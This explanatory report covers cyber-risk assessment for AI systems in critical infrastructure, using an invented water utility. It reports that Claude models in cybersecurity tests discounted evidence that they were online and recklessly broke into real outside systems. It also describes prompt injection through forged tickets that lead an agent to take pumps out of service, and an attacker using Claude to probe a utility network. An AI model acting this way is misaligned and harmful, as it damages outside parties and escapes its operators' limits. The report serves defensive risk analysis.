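# Cyber-risk assessment for AI systems: critical infrastructure, risk scores and the estimation of exposure

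## What a cyber-risk assessment measures and what AI changes

A cyber-risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong with a computer system, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Operators use it to decide which weaknesses to fix first and how much to spend on them, and regulators ask to see the result. The methods were developed for software that follows written rules and for attackers who had to learn the technical skills themselves. Neither can be safely assumed now, because some systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and some attackers hand much of the technical work to an AI model.

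### Critical infrastructure and an invented water utility

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would endanger safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, transport and payments. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. A typical example is the programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps or valves according to a program, so its faults have physical effects. In July 2026 attackers reached controllers at American water utilities over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, which cut the operators off from their own equipment. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026),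 and the effects included flooding and lost pressure, which can let untreated ground water seep into the pipes. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that more than 100 systems were hit that month.

The rest of this report uses an invented water utility as its running example. The utility serves 200,000 people and pumps treated water up to reservoirs, from which it flows down to customers. A trained model forecasts hourly demand for the next two days from past use, the weather and the calendar. A scheduling program turns the forecast into start and stop times for the pumps, and the controllers carry them out. The utility also runs an agent, a program that acts on a language model's output. The agent reads maintenance tickets from staff, contractors and customers and issues work orders, including orders to take a pump out of service. Most reservoirs have a float switch that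 starts the pumps when the water is low, regardless of the schedule. One hilltop district of 5,000 people has no such switch.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The assessor answers with a list in which each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* that it would do. The risk is the whole list:

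R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

For the water utility, with made-up numbers, a very short list might look like this.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | People affected | Harm, in person-hours without water | Chance of at least this much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast runs too low and the hilltop district loses pressure for two hours | 20% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25.2% |
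| A forged ticket leads the agent to order a healthy pump out of service; repairs take four hours | 5% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 5.2% |
| An attacker locks the operators out of the controllers for five hours | 0.2% | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

The last column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row, on the assumption that at most one of these events happens in a year. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of this column against harm the risk curve.

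People often define risk as probability times consequence, and the table shows why Kaplan and Garrick object. Every line has the same product, 2,000 person-hours a year, so a manager who looked only at the product would have no reason to prefer one hill losing water for an evening every five years to a whole city losing it once in five hundred. Kaplan and Garrick therefore define risk as probability *and* consequence, and keep the curve. Because the probabilities are themselves uncertain, they end up with a family of curves. Many assessments are much less detailed. Paté-Cornell (2025) separates quantitative risk analysis, which computes probabilities and consequences, from qualitative analysis, whose results are adjectives such as "small".

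The 5% for forged tickets expresses a degree of confidence, since no utility has a long record of such events to count. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which measures a state of knowledge. They use a lottery to relate the two. Giving the forged ticket a probability of 0.05 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 50 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. On this view, an analyst with little data should still give a number, but should also show how wide the uncertainty is. Risk also depends on what the person assessing it knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who would have called it perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox because he didn't know somebody had put a rattlesnake in it.

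Critics have long complained that such lists miss the dangerous scenario because nobody thought of it. Kaplan and Garrick add a final line for everything else and ask what probability it deserves. Assessors always have some evidence, because nothing on that line has happened yet, but its strength depends on how long the system has run unchanged. Three uneventful months since a utility last retrained its forecasting model provide very little evidence compared with a relay's twenty uneventful years. A system with learned components therefore needs a higher probability for that line than the older plant beside it.

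Vulnerability, severity and exposure are easy to confuse with risk. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. Severity is how bad that flaw is in itself, whether or not anyone exploits it. Exposure is the part of an organisation, sector or country that a given event would harm, which is 5,000 people in the table's top line and 200,000 in the bottom one. (Security agencies also call a device "exposed" when outsiders can connect to it, but "reachable from the internet" is clearer.) A severe flaw in an isolated controller with a standby pump beside it may carry little risk, while a factory-set password on a reachable controller may carry a great deal. The FBI and EPA found that the extent of the harm in the July attacks depended on two facts that a severity score doesn't include: whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

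### Three ways AI enters the picture

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sorts AI risks to infrastructure into three categories, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then used in its guidelines for owners and operators, according to IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* defines them. Attacks using AI are those in which AI helps to plan, enhance or scale up a physical or cyber attack. Attacks targeting AI systems are aimed at the AI that supports infrastructure. Failures in AI design and implementation are shortcomings in how people planned, built or ran an AI tool, and they need no attacker. There was a case of each in 2026.

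In January, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's language model Claude to explore it. The industrial security firm Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude identified a server that links the office network to the control systems, researched the vendor's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos saw no further sign that the attacker had breached the control systems.

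The attacker in Monterrey used techniques that were already public, but made the tools in hours rather than days or weeks, by Dragos' estimate. The attacker also targeted OT, despite having shown no earlier interest in it and little understanding of it. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes a similar pattern. Attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers with known flaws. The agencies report reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, but no damage so far. Attackers' use of AI has mostly raised the probabilities of scenarios already on the list.

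The evidence does not support counting July's flooding and depressurisation of water systems as uplift, the gain in success, volume or choice of targets that attackers get from AI. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) comes close to doing so by linking the AI-generated script to a type of device that played a key role in the water attacks. But the FBI and EPA's notice on those attacks concerns controllers from another maker, Rockwell Automation, and does not mention AI.

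The attackers who stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October used one of the company's own AI tools. According to the company's incident report, as retold in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), they got malware onto an engineer's computer through a sham job interview, then used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers, and within four minutes they had drained five wallets of one currency.

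The Binance case fits CISA's category only loosely. The attackers were working from a machine they already controlled, so the tool may have behaved as its makers intended, but for the wrong person. For the water utility, the risk depends both on whether someone can fool the maintenance agent and on what the agent's permissions let it reach once someone has stolen a supervisor's login.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic (2026) judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These were failures of design and implementation, caused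 by a fault in the test set-up and by behaviour that training had produced, and no outsider had to exploit either.

To the owners of those outside systems, the same events looked like attacks using AI. The categories overlap and are best used to help find scenarios, but they also affect the estimates. An assessor may be able to estimate the rate of failures from past operation. Past rates are a poorer guide to attacks, because attackers watch the defence and adapt to it.

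### Why learned components are hard to assess

An engineer assessing a pump controller can read its program, work out what each input should produce, and test whether it does. Several parts of this procedure do not work for a learned component.

A cyber-risk assessment of an AI system breaks down first because nobody writes down everything a trained model should and should not do, so there is no complete specification to test it against. In *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024) note that some abilities of large generative models were discovered only after deployment. They mention dozens that nobody had designed in, including multi-step arithmetic and operating other AI systems to generate code. An assessor can't list the scenarios that depend on an undiscovered ability. The utility bought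 its agent to sort tickets, but if the agent can also write working code for the pump controllers, the assessor's list is missing at least one scenario.

A language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the agent can read the same ticket twice and issue two different work orders. Suppose it mishandles a certain ticket once in 200 readings. A tester who runs that ticket 50 times has a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of seeing no error, and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Switching off the random draw only partly helps, because a small change of wording can still change the result. The one-in-200 rate also holds only for ordinary tickets. An attacker will rewrite a ticket until the agent mishandles it, and the failure rate for that version may be close to 100%.

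The demand forecast is steadier, since the same figures normally give the same answer, but it can become outdated. If a bottling plant opens in the hilltop district, the model keeps producing plausible forecasts that are now too low, and no alarm is triggered because nothing has broken. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that models may degrade over time and need periodic retraining on fresh data. ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure* describes a similar case, in which a system that balances load on a power grid handles routine conditions well but fails on something outside its training data.

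When the district loses pressure, the engineers will want to know why. They could find the line in a controller's program that stopped the pump, but the forecast comes from numerical weights, often many thousands of them, and no single weight explains it. The engineers may be unable to tell a one-off result from a fault that will recur every warm evening, and they need to know which it is to fill in the probability column. The agent will give a reason for its work order if asked, but that reason is also generated output and may not match the computation that led to the order. ANSI calls this a fundamental problem in settings where regulators and engineers need a traceable justification.

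AI also changes how flaws are repaired. The owner of a Siemens controller with a known flaw can install firmware in which the manufacturer has corrected the faulty code. Prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions, has no faulty line of code to correct. An agent can be made to follow a command to isolate pump 3 at the end of a ticket because it receives both instructions and data as text. The supplier can retrain the model or screen the tickets. Both reduce the attacker's chances but don't remove the vulnerability, and retraining may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. A screening filter that is itself a trained model can have the same weakness; Camacho and colleagues cite spam detectors that are easily fooled by crafted emails.

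Older technology has some of these problems too. Many plants run code whose programmers retired long ago, and pumps can wear out unnoticed. But a patient engineer could recover the rules in the old code, whereas a trained model has no such rules to recover. The model is also exposed to all the ordinary weaknesses of the computer it runs on. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology study classes a flaw as a software flaw if it would persist without the AI. By that test, a factory-set password on the agent's server is a software flaw, while the forged ticket is a flaw of the AI.

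In practice, much of the protection comes from safeguards that don't rely on the model. The float switches in the reservoirs, for example, limit the harm a bad forecast can do, whatever its cause. ANSI points to a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls.

### The assessor's steps

For the water utility, the work runs in this order.

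1. Map what depends on the AI. The assessor traces the forecast through the schedule to the pumps and the districts they serve, and records who supplies each part. This step turns up surprises. Some of the five organisations interviewed for the British study were unaware that their operations used AI at all, which puts them in the position of the man with the mailbox.
2. Score each known flaw for severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.
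3. Score the weaknesses peculiar to agents and language models, such as the forged ticket.
4. Rank the scenarios on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and impact categories.
5. Judge what attackers can do with current AI, largely from tests of models on simulated networks.
6. Build a probability model for the scenarios where a ranking is too coarse to support the decision, using specialists' estimates where records are missing.
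7. Widen the view to the sector, where many utilities may depend on one supplier; it was for assessments at this level that GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), an official audit, called for better guidance.

The results go to whoever decides on safeguards. When the utility retrains the forecasting model, or the supplier replaces the model behind the agent, the assessor has to return to the map, because the earlier tests examined a component that is no longer in service.

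## Mapping what depends on the AI system

Before scoring anything, assessors draw a dependency map, which records what a system needs to work and whom its failure would harm.

### Drawing the boundary

For each AI component, the assessor records what it reads, what it can act on, who supplies it, and which services fail if it stops or makes an error. Entries for the water utility's two components might look like this.

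| | Demand forecast | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Past use, weather, calendar | Tickets from staff, contractors and customers |
| Can act on | Pump times, through the scheduling program | Work orders, including orders to take a pump out of service |
| Supplier | A forecasting firm, which rents servers from a cloud company | A software firm, which sends each ticket to an AI developer's language model |
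| If it stops | The last forecast covers up to two days; after that, staff schedule the pumps by hand | Staff write the work orders, more slowly |
| If it errs | The hilltop district may lose pressure | A healthy pump may go out of service |

The forecast reaches the pumps only through the scheduling program, so a map without that program would show no way for the forecast to cause harm. Someone asked to assess "the AI" could easily leave the program out because it contains no AI. A workable rule is to follow every output until it reaches equipment or a person, and every input back to whoever could change it. This puts customers on the map, since any of them can write a ticket. Under "can act on", the assessor should list everything the agent's login permits. If the login also allows changes to the pump schedule, the map needs a line from the agent to the schedule, even if the agent has never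 changed it.

Outages and wrong outputs need separate entries because a safeguard against one often misses the other. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account-data system if that system failed to respond. During an outage in October 2025, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't activate and the site locked out legitimate customers, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The utility's forecast has a similar weakness, because an alarm for a missing forecast won't catch a wrong one.

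The assessor can also check the map in reverse, starting from a service that must not fail, as the consequence-first methods for whole sectors do.

### Four kinds of dependency

Most maps of this sort take their vocabulary from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which sorts the connections between infrastructures into four classes. A dependency runs one way, while an interdependency exists when two infrastructures rely on each other. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) adopts this distinction from the earlier paper.

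A physical dependency is a need for another infrastructure's material output. In the excerpts that Penn State World Campus reprints, the example is a railway and a coal-fired power station, each of which supplies something the other needs. The water utility's pumps depend physically on the electricity company. A cyber dependency is a need for information that arrives over a network. The forecast, the weather data behind it and the agent's link to its language model are all cyber dependencies.

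Infrastructures are geographically dependent when one local event can disturb them all. Rinaldi and colleagues describe a power line and a fibre-optic cable attached to the same bridge. Neither needs the other to work, but damage to the bridge can cut both. If the utility's main internet line and its backup cross the river on the same bridge, they count as a single line when assessing geographic dependence, even if two companies sell them.

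The fourth class, logical dependency, covers everything else and usually works through human decisions. Cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the roads, so congestion depends on the oil market with no pipe or cable between them. Similarly, if the electricity company introduces a low night tariff, thousands of households might set their washing machines to run at 2 a.m., making the water utility's forecast wrong because it was trained on their old habits. Logical dependencies are easy to leave off a map because there is no equipment to trace. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, write that ways to quantify them remain under-explored, more than twenty years after the class was named.

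The classes overlap, as Rinaldi and colleagues note. A forecasting model that many utilities rent is a cyber dependency for each of them, but it also resembles the bridge because one event can disturb them all, even though they have no connection to one another and may be a thousand miles apart.

### Dependence in both directions

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on December 3, that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications networks, while the AI itself needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications, "so the dependencies run both ways". Investment is also going to a handful of private companies. And as AI displaces human labour, people will have fewer chances to step in or reverse course while something is going wrong.

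Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern starting again with AI, with higher stakes. A failed model at a bank might produce an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a water utility might cut off the water supply. They want operators and governments to build in resilience now, before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive.

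There is good evidence that AI depends on infrastructure. In October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the main power feed to one of Google's London data centres. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports about six hours of disruption to banks, courts and hospitals. Google partly blamed the logic in a programmable controller, which had not checked both the voltage and the physical position of a breaker. The water utility runs its pumps with the same kind of device. In March of that year, drone strikes cut the power to AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and some of the water used to fight the fires did further damage.

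There is less evidence for a complete loop, in which a failed AI system would cut off the power or water it runs on. The London fault ran one way, from a cable to Google's customers. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that an AI failure could spread far from where it began because electricity and information technology often act as hubs at which failures escalate, but they base this on the structure of the networks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reasons similarly. It warns in a report that one attack on the AI industry's technology could cascade across several other industries, and it asks the US government to designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure. SC Media summarises the report in *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

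An assessor can judge how dangerous a suspected dependency loop is by estimating how quickly a failure would travel around it. Suppose the water utility also supplies cooling water to the data centre that computes its forecast. A burst main could stop the cooling and then the forecast, but the pumps would keep following the last forecast for up to two days, which is probably long enough to repair the main. If the forecast were recomputed every ten minutes and nobody stored the old one, the same loop would be dangerous.

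### One model at a hundred utilities

A common-cause failure is the failure of many systems at once because they share a component or supplier. Suppose 100 utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, so that on average one fails per year. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year depends on whether they share a component or supplier that could make them fail together.

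If the failures are independent, the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 100

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k utilities out of 100. The first term accounts for most of the sum. It is the product of the number of ways to pick ten utilities (about 1.73 × 10¹³), the chance that a given ten all fail (10⁻²⁰) and the chance that the other ninety all survive (0.405), which comes to 7.0 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining terms bring the total to 7.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 13 million.

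Now suppose that a tenth of each utility's risk comes from a forecasting model that all 100 share. In any year there is a 0.1% chance that the model fails, and then it fails everywhere. Each utility's own causes must make up the rest of its 1%, so their probability q satisfies

1 − 0.999 × (1 − q) = 0.01

which gives q = 0.901%. Ten or more utilities fail if the shared model fails, or if it holds and ten fail separately:

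P(X ≥ 10) = 0.001 + 0.999 × (2.9 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.001

The odds have risen from one in 13 million to one in a thousand. The expected number of failures is still one a year, because the shared model contributes 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 and the separate causes contribute 0.9.

No single utility would notice the change, because its own risk is 1% either way. The sector's records would also be unlikely to show it, because the shared model has a 99% chance of getting through a decade without failing. The records might even look slightly better than before, since the chance of a year with no failures rises from 36.6% to 40.4%. An analyst who estimated the risk of a bad year from ten years of incident reports would therefore probably underestimate it.

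Reliability engineers call the shared fraction, here a tenth, the beta factor. For a trained model it has to be a judgement, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. With a beta factor of one hundredth, the odds would be about one in ten thousand, still more than a thousand times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

Splitting the utilities between two suppliers makes a large failure more likely, but makes losing every utility much less likely. Suppose each supplier's model serves 50 utilities and has its own 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance of a year with ten or more utility failures then doubles, to about one in 500, because there are two models that could fail. But one model's failure now takes down 50 utilities instead of 100. Both models would have to fail in the same year to take down all 100, and the chance of that is one in a million if the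 suppliers share no dependencies. If both rent servers in the same data centre, a single failure there could still take down all 100.

### What large outages have shown

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that disabled 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of the world's Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*), but they belonged to organisations that many people rely on. A map that only counted machines would have made CrowdStrike look unimportant. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (Parametrix, 2024) estimates that the outage affected 125 of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, and caused them $5.4 billion in direct losses.

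Losses varied widely by sector. All six airlines in the group lost money, an average of $143 million each, and health-care companies lost $1.9 billion in total. Manufacturing, the largest sector by revenue, lost $36 million in total. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the differences between sectors are too large to come from its method alone.

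The AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 began with a fault in the address records that tell other computers where to find a database service. AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates those records, so that the failure of one would do no harm. One copy was running unusually slowly and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old set during cleanup, which left the record empty, and the automatic system could not repair it. Such redundancy protects against a broken machine but not against a design flaw that all the copies share. Here the flaw was in how the copies interacted, so a single copy could not have failed in the same way.

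Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. While the database was unreachable, many of AWS's physical servers lost their registration with the system that manages them. When that system tried to re-register them all, the registrations expired faster than it could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from that state. A supplier's promised repair time for one component is therefore a poor guide to how long the services built on it will be down.

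Nine days later, an inadvertent configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers other companies' websites and applications (Actuarial Review, *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*). Microsoft had a larger failure on November 12, 2026, when its email service and several related products went down around the world. According to Haranas, a recent update coincided with a bug that overwhelmed the servers and with capacity that was already low for an unrelated reason. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding (Hinton, 2026, *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*). Sheriff's offices, courts, state agencies and hospitals lost email (Sellers, 2026, *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage*).

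Even the length of that outage depends on the definition. Microsoft's preliminary report gives 23 hours and 50 minutes of customer impact. The analytics firm CyberCube counts 18 hours of severe disruption and about 38 hours in total (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). An operator that plans for "a one-day outage" should state which definition it is using.

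None of these failures began in a learned component, and none was an attack. They are evidence about shared suppliers, so they apply to AI to the extent that AI suppliers are shared in the same way. Haranas's list for 2026 includes outages of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and a utility's maintenance agent could run on either model. People noticed all of these failures, but a shared forecasting model that erred in the same direction at 100 utilities might go unnoticed for much longer, because each utility would see only its own low reservoir and look for a local cause.

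### How insurers add up the losses

Insurers have a financial reason to study common causes of loss. Other customers' premiums can pay for a fire at one customer's premises, but not for claims from thousands of customers after a single event. Insurers call this accumulation. To estimate it, a modeller lists which customers depend on which suppliers, assumes that one supplier fails for a set time, calculates each customer's loss, applies the terms of each policy and adds up the results.

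Insurance payouts can depend more on the policy terms than on the outage. Suppose 100 utilities each lose $20,000 for every hour a shared supplier is down, and each has a policy that pays only for losses after the first 12 hours, up to $500,000.

| Length of outage | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $20 million | $0 |
| 24 hours | $48 million | $24 million |
| 38 hours | $76 million | $50 million |

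The last figure has reached the limit, so a longer outage would not increase the insurer's loss. If there is a 0.1% chance of a 38-hour outage in a year, the expected insured loss from it is $50,000, but the maximum is $50 million. "Expected loss and maximum exposure are different questions," Nir Perry of the modelling firm Cyberwrite told Hinton. Kaplan and Garrick made the same objection to multiplying probability by consequence. Here, the difference affects how much money an insurer must hold in reserve.

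Actual estimates are much less precise than the arithmetic. For the AWS outage, CyberCube estimated insured losses of between $38 million and $581 million. Its model suggested the outage had affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in all, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. For the Microsoft outage, Howard collected estimates from under $100 million (CyberCube) to $700 million (the broker Acrisure). Much of the disagreement is about how many policies cover an accidental failure at an outside supplier, and whether customers can prove they lost income rather than just time.

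Insured losses are also a poor guide to the harm done, because insurance covers only a small share of the total. Parametrix expected it to cover 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike losses it counted. CyberCube put the insured part at $400 million to $1.5 billion, which Cybersecurity Dive reports might still be the worst single loss in twenty years of cyber insurance. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) cites an estimate that insurance covers only around 1% of cyber losses of all kinds worldwide.

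Insurers write scenarios for events that have never happened. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and a Cambridge research centre estimated that a hypothetical attack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) has drawn up AI scenarios for each class of insurance. In one, which is close to the running example, an error in an AI-controlled drinking-water system causes contamination, and people claim for illness and medical expenses. Such scenarios show which policies might have to pay out, but not how likely the event is.

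Whether AI creates a new source of accumulation is disputed. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re thinks it does, because so many products rely on a small number of model providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). Analysts at a rival broker, Guy Carpenter, have explored the opposite thesis in Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, that AI makes cyber events more frequent and more severe but doesn't by itself create the single points of failure that catastrophe models usually focus on. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* says that model providers become shared points of failure if AI turns from a helpful extra into something that operations can't run without.

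CyberCube's condition seems decisive, and an assessor can check it for each customer. The water utility can run for weeks without its agent. Without the forecast, it can still supply most of the city because of the float switches, but not the hilltop district.

### Why the maps are incomplete

All of these calculations assume that somebody knows who depends on whom, but often nobody does. The forecasting firm may refuse to say which cloud company it uses, or where, because it considers the design a trade secret or because a published list would help attackers. Its own suppliers may also refuse to say what they use. The utility might therefore buy a second forecast as a backup without learning that both run in the same building.

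Sometimes the supplier doesn't know what its service depends on either. During the AWS outage, a fault in Virginia stopped some logins to Redshift, a data-analysis service, for customers in every region of the world, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia wherever the customer was. A European company could have mapped every AWS service it used, region by region, and found no dependency on Virginia. In February 2026, a clean-up job at the network company Cloudflare mistakenly withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. Some of those affected may not have recognised Cloudflare as the source, according to an analysis that Haranas cites.

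The British government's interviews found unrecorded use of AI, which leaves other gaps in the map. A supplier may add an AI feature in a routine update, or a maintenance planner may start pasting tickets into a public chatbot. Emergencies also create new dependencies. Sellers suggests that the bigger risk for insurers in the Microsoft outage may have been what staff did to keep working. If the water utility's planners moved their tickets to personal email accounts for a day, the agent would be reading text that had come through a supplier that nobody had mapped.

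Many organisations haven't made anyone responsible for keeping the map current. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported on a workshop for infrastructure operators where one participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another. Participants also said that operators have established channels for warning each other about cyber incidents but no equivalent for AI, and that poorer operators lack the staff for any of this work.

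Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for mapping and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible. A utility can do a modest version itself by putting questions about subcontractors into the contract, logging which outside addresses its systems contact, and switching off the forecast for a day in mild weather, with staff standing by, to see what else stops. Where a supplier won't answer, the assessor should write "unknown" on the map and assume a shared cause until there is evidence against one. This will sometimes overstate the risk, but leaving the space blank would amount to assuming independence, and the calculation for the 100 utilities shows how large that error can be.

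### What stops a cascade

Collapse is usually not inevitable, even when a dependency map shows many links. During the AWS outage, servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their database in other regions could still reach those copies. The cable fault in London affected one of three zones. CyberCube expected modest claims from the Microsoft outage, partly because workarounds were widely available. In Parametrix's view, the CrowdStrike event similarly showed the limits of such an event as well as its possible extent.

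Many of the best barriers do not involve computers. In its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on services that keep people alive, the Institute for Security and Technology expects effective solutions to come often from outside cybersecurity. Water, for example, can be stored, so a full reservoir supplies its district for hours with every pump off. This gives staff time to switch to manual operation, the fallback that mattered in the July attacks.

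The sector's risk depends heavily on how reliably utilities can operate by hand. In the earlier example, when the model shared by 100 utilities fails and each has a 95% chance of coping by hand, about five will suffer a real failure, and the chance of ten or more is only 2.8%. The yearly odds of ten or more failures then fall from one in a thousand to about one in 35,000. If each utility has a 90% chance of coping, the expected number of failures is ten, the chance of ten or more is 55%, and the yearly odds are about one in 1,800. A fallback that works nine times out of ten therefore reduces the sector's risk of a very bad year by slightly less than half.

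That makes Pendleton and colleagues' argument about labour more pressing than it might look. A utility that has relied on its forecast for five years may no longer employ anyone who has scheduled the pumps by hand, so the reliability of its fallback could fall from 95% to 90% without any change on the map. The calculation also assumes that the utilities cope or fail independently. If they all plan to call the same contractor, they share another possible cause of failure.

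Operators can decide in advance where people must stay involved. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements. Full automation suits tasks too fast for people, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds. In steady operation, a person supervises the system and can override it. For decisions with serious consequences, the system can't proceed without a person's approval, and in a crisis people set the goals and limits. Under this scheme, the forecast could run under supervision, while an order to take a pump out of service would need an engineer's approval. Sharma and Pursiainen add that a constant stream of alerts can overload the people supervising.

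*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, argued that American policy on AI security should make the ability to keep operating a central aim. The report drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. For the water utility, the cheapest step toward that aim is probably a float switch in the hilltop reservoir. The switch would protect those 5,000 people from a bad forecast, whoever supplied it, but it couldn't help them if the agent had ordered their only pump out of service.

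## Scoring a single flaw with CVSS

After mapping the dependencies, the assessor can list the known flaws in each component and work out how severe each one is. A known flaw in a product usually has a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2025-32711, and a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the CVE list, and FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains CVSS. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where analysts add details to each CVE, such as a score and the affected versions.

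### How a vector becomes a number

CVSS 4.0, the current version, starts with eleven multiple-choice questions called base metrics. Five concern how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. The other six concern the damage to the vulnerable system and to any other systems the attack reaches. The table gives the answers for the forged ticket at the water utility, assuming that anyone can submit a ticket through the website without logging in.

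| Metric | Question | Forged ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close must the attacker get? | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Must the attacker get round a defence? | Low |
| Attack requirements (AT) | Does the attack need special conditions at the target? | None |
| Privileges required (PR) | Does the attacker need an account? | None |
| User interaction (UI) | Must somebody else do something? | None |
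| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | Can the attacker read the agent's data, control its output or stop it? | None, high, none |
| The same for subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | Can the attacker do this to the pumps? | None, none, high |

In shorthand, the answers form a vector: CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:H.

Version 3.1, which many databases still use, puts the answers into a formula. For version 4.0, FIRST sorted the possible vectors into 270 groups and scored the groups using specialists' judgements. Debian's *CVSS::v4*, a program that calculates the score, reduces a vector to six digits and looks them up in a table. The forged ticket becomes 001100, which has a score of 9.3 in the table. A 0 is the worst value for each digit. The first 1 means that the attacker controls the agent's output but not its data,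 and the second means that the harm to other systems is serious but has not been marked as a danger to human safety.

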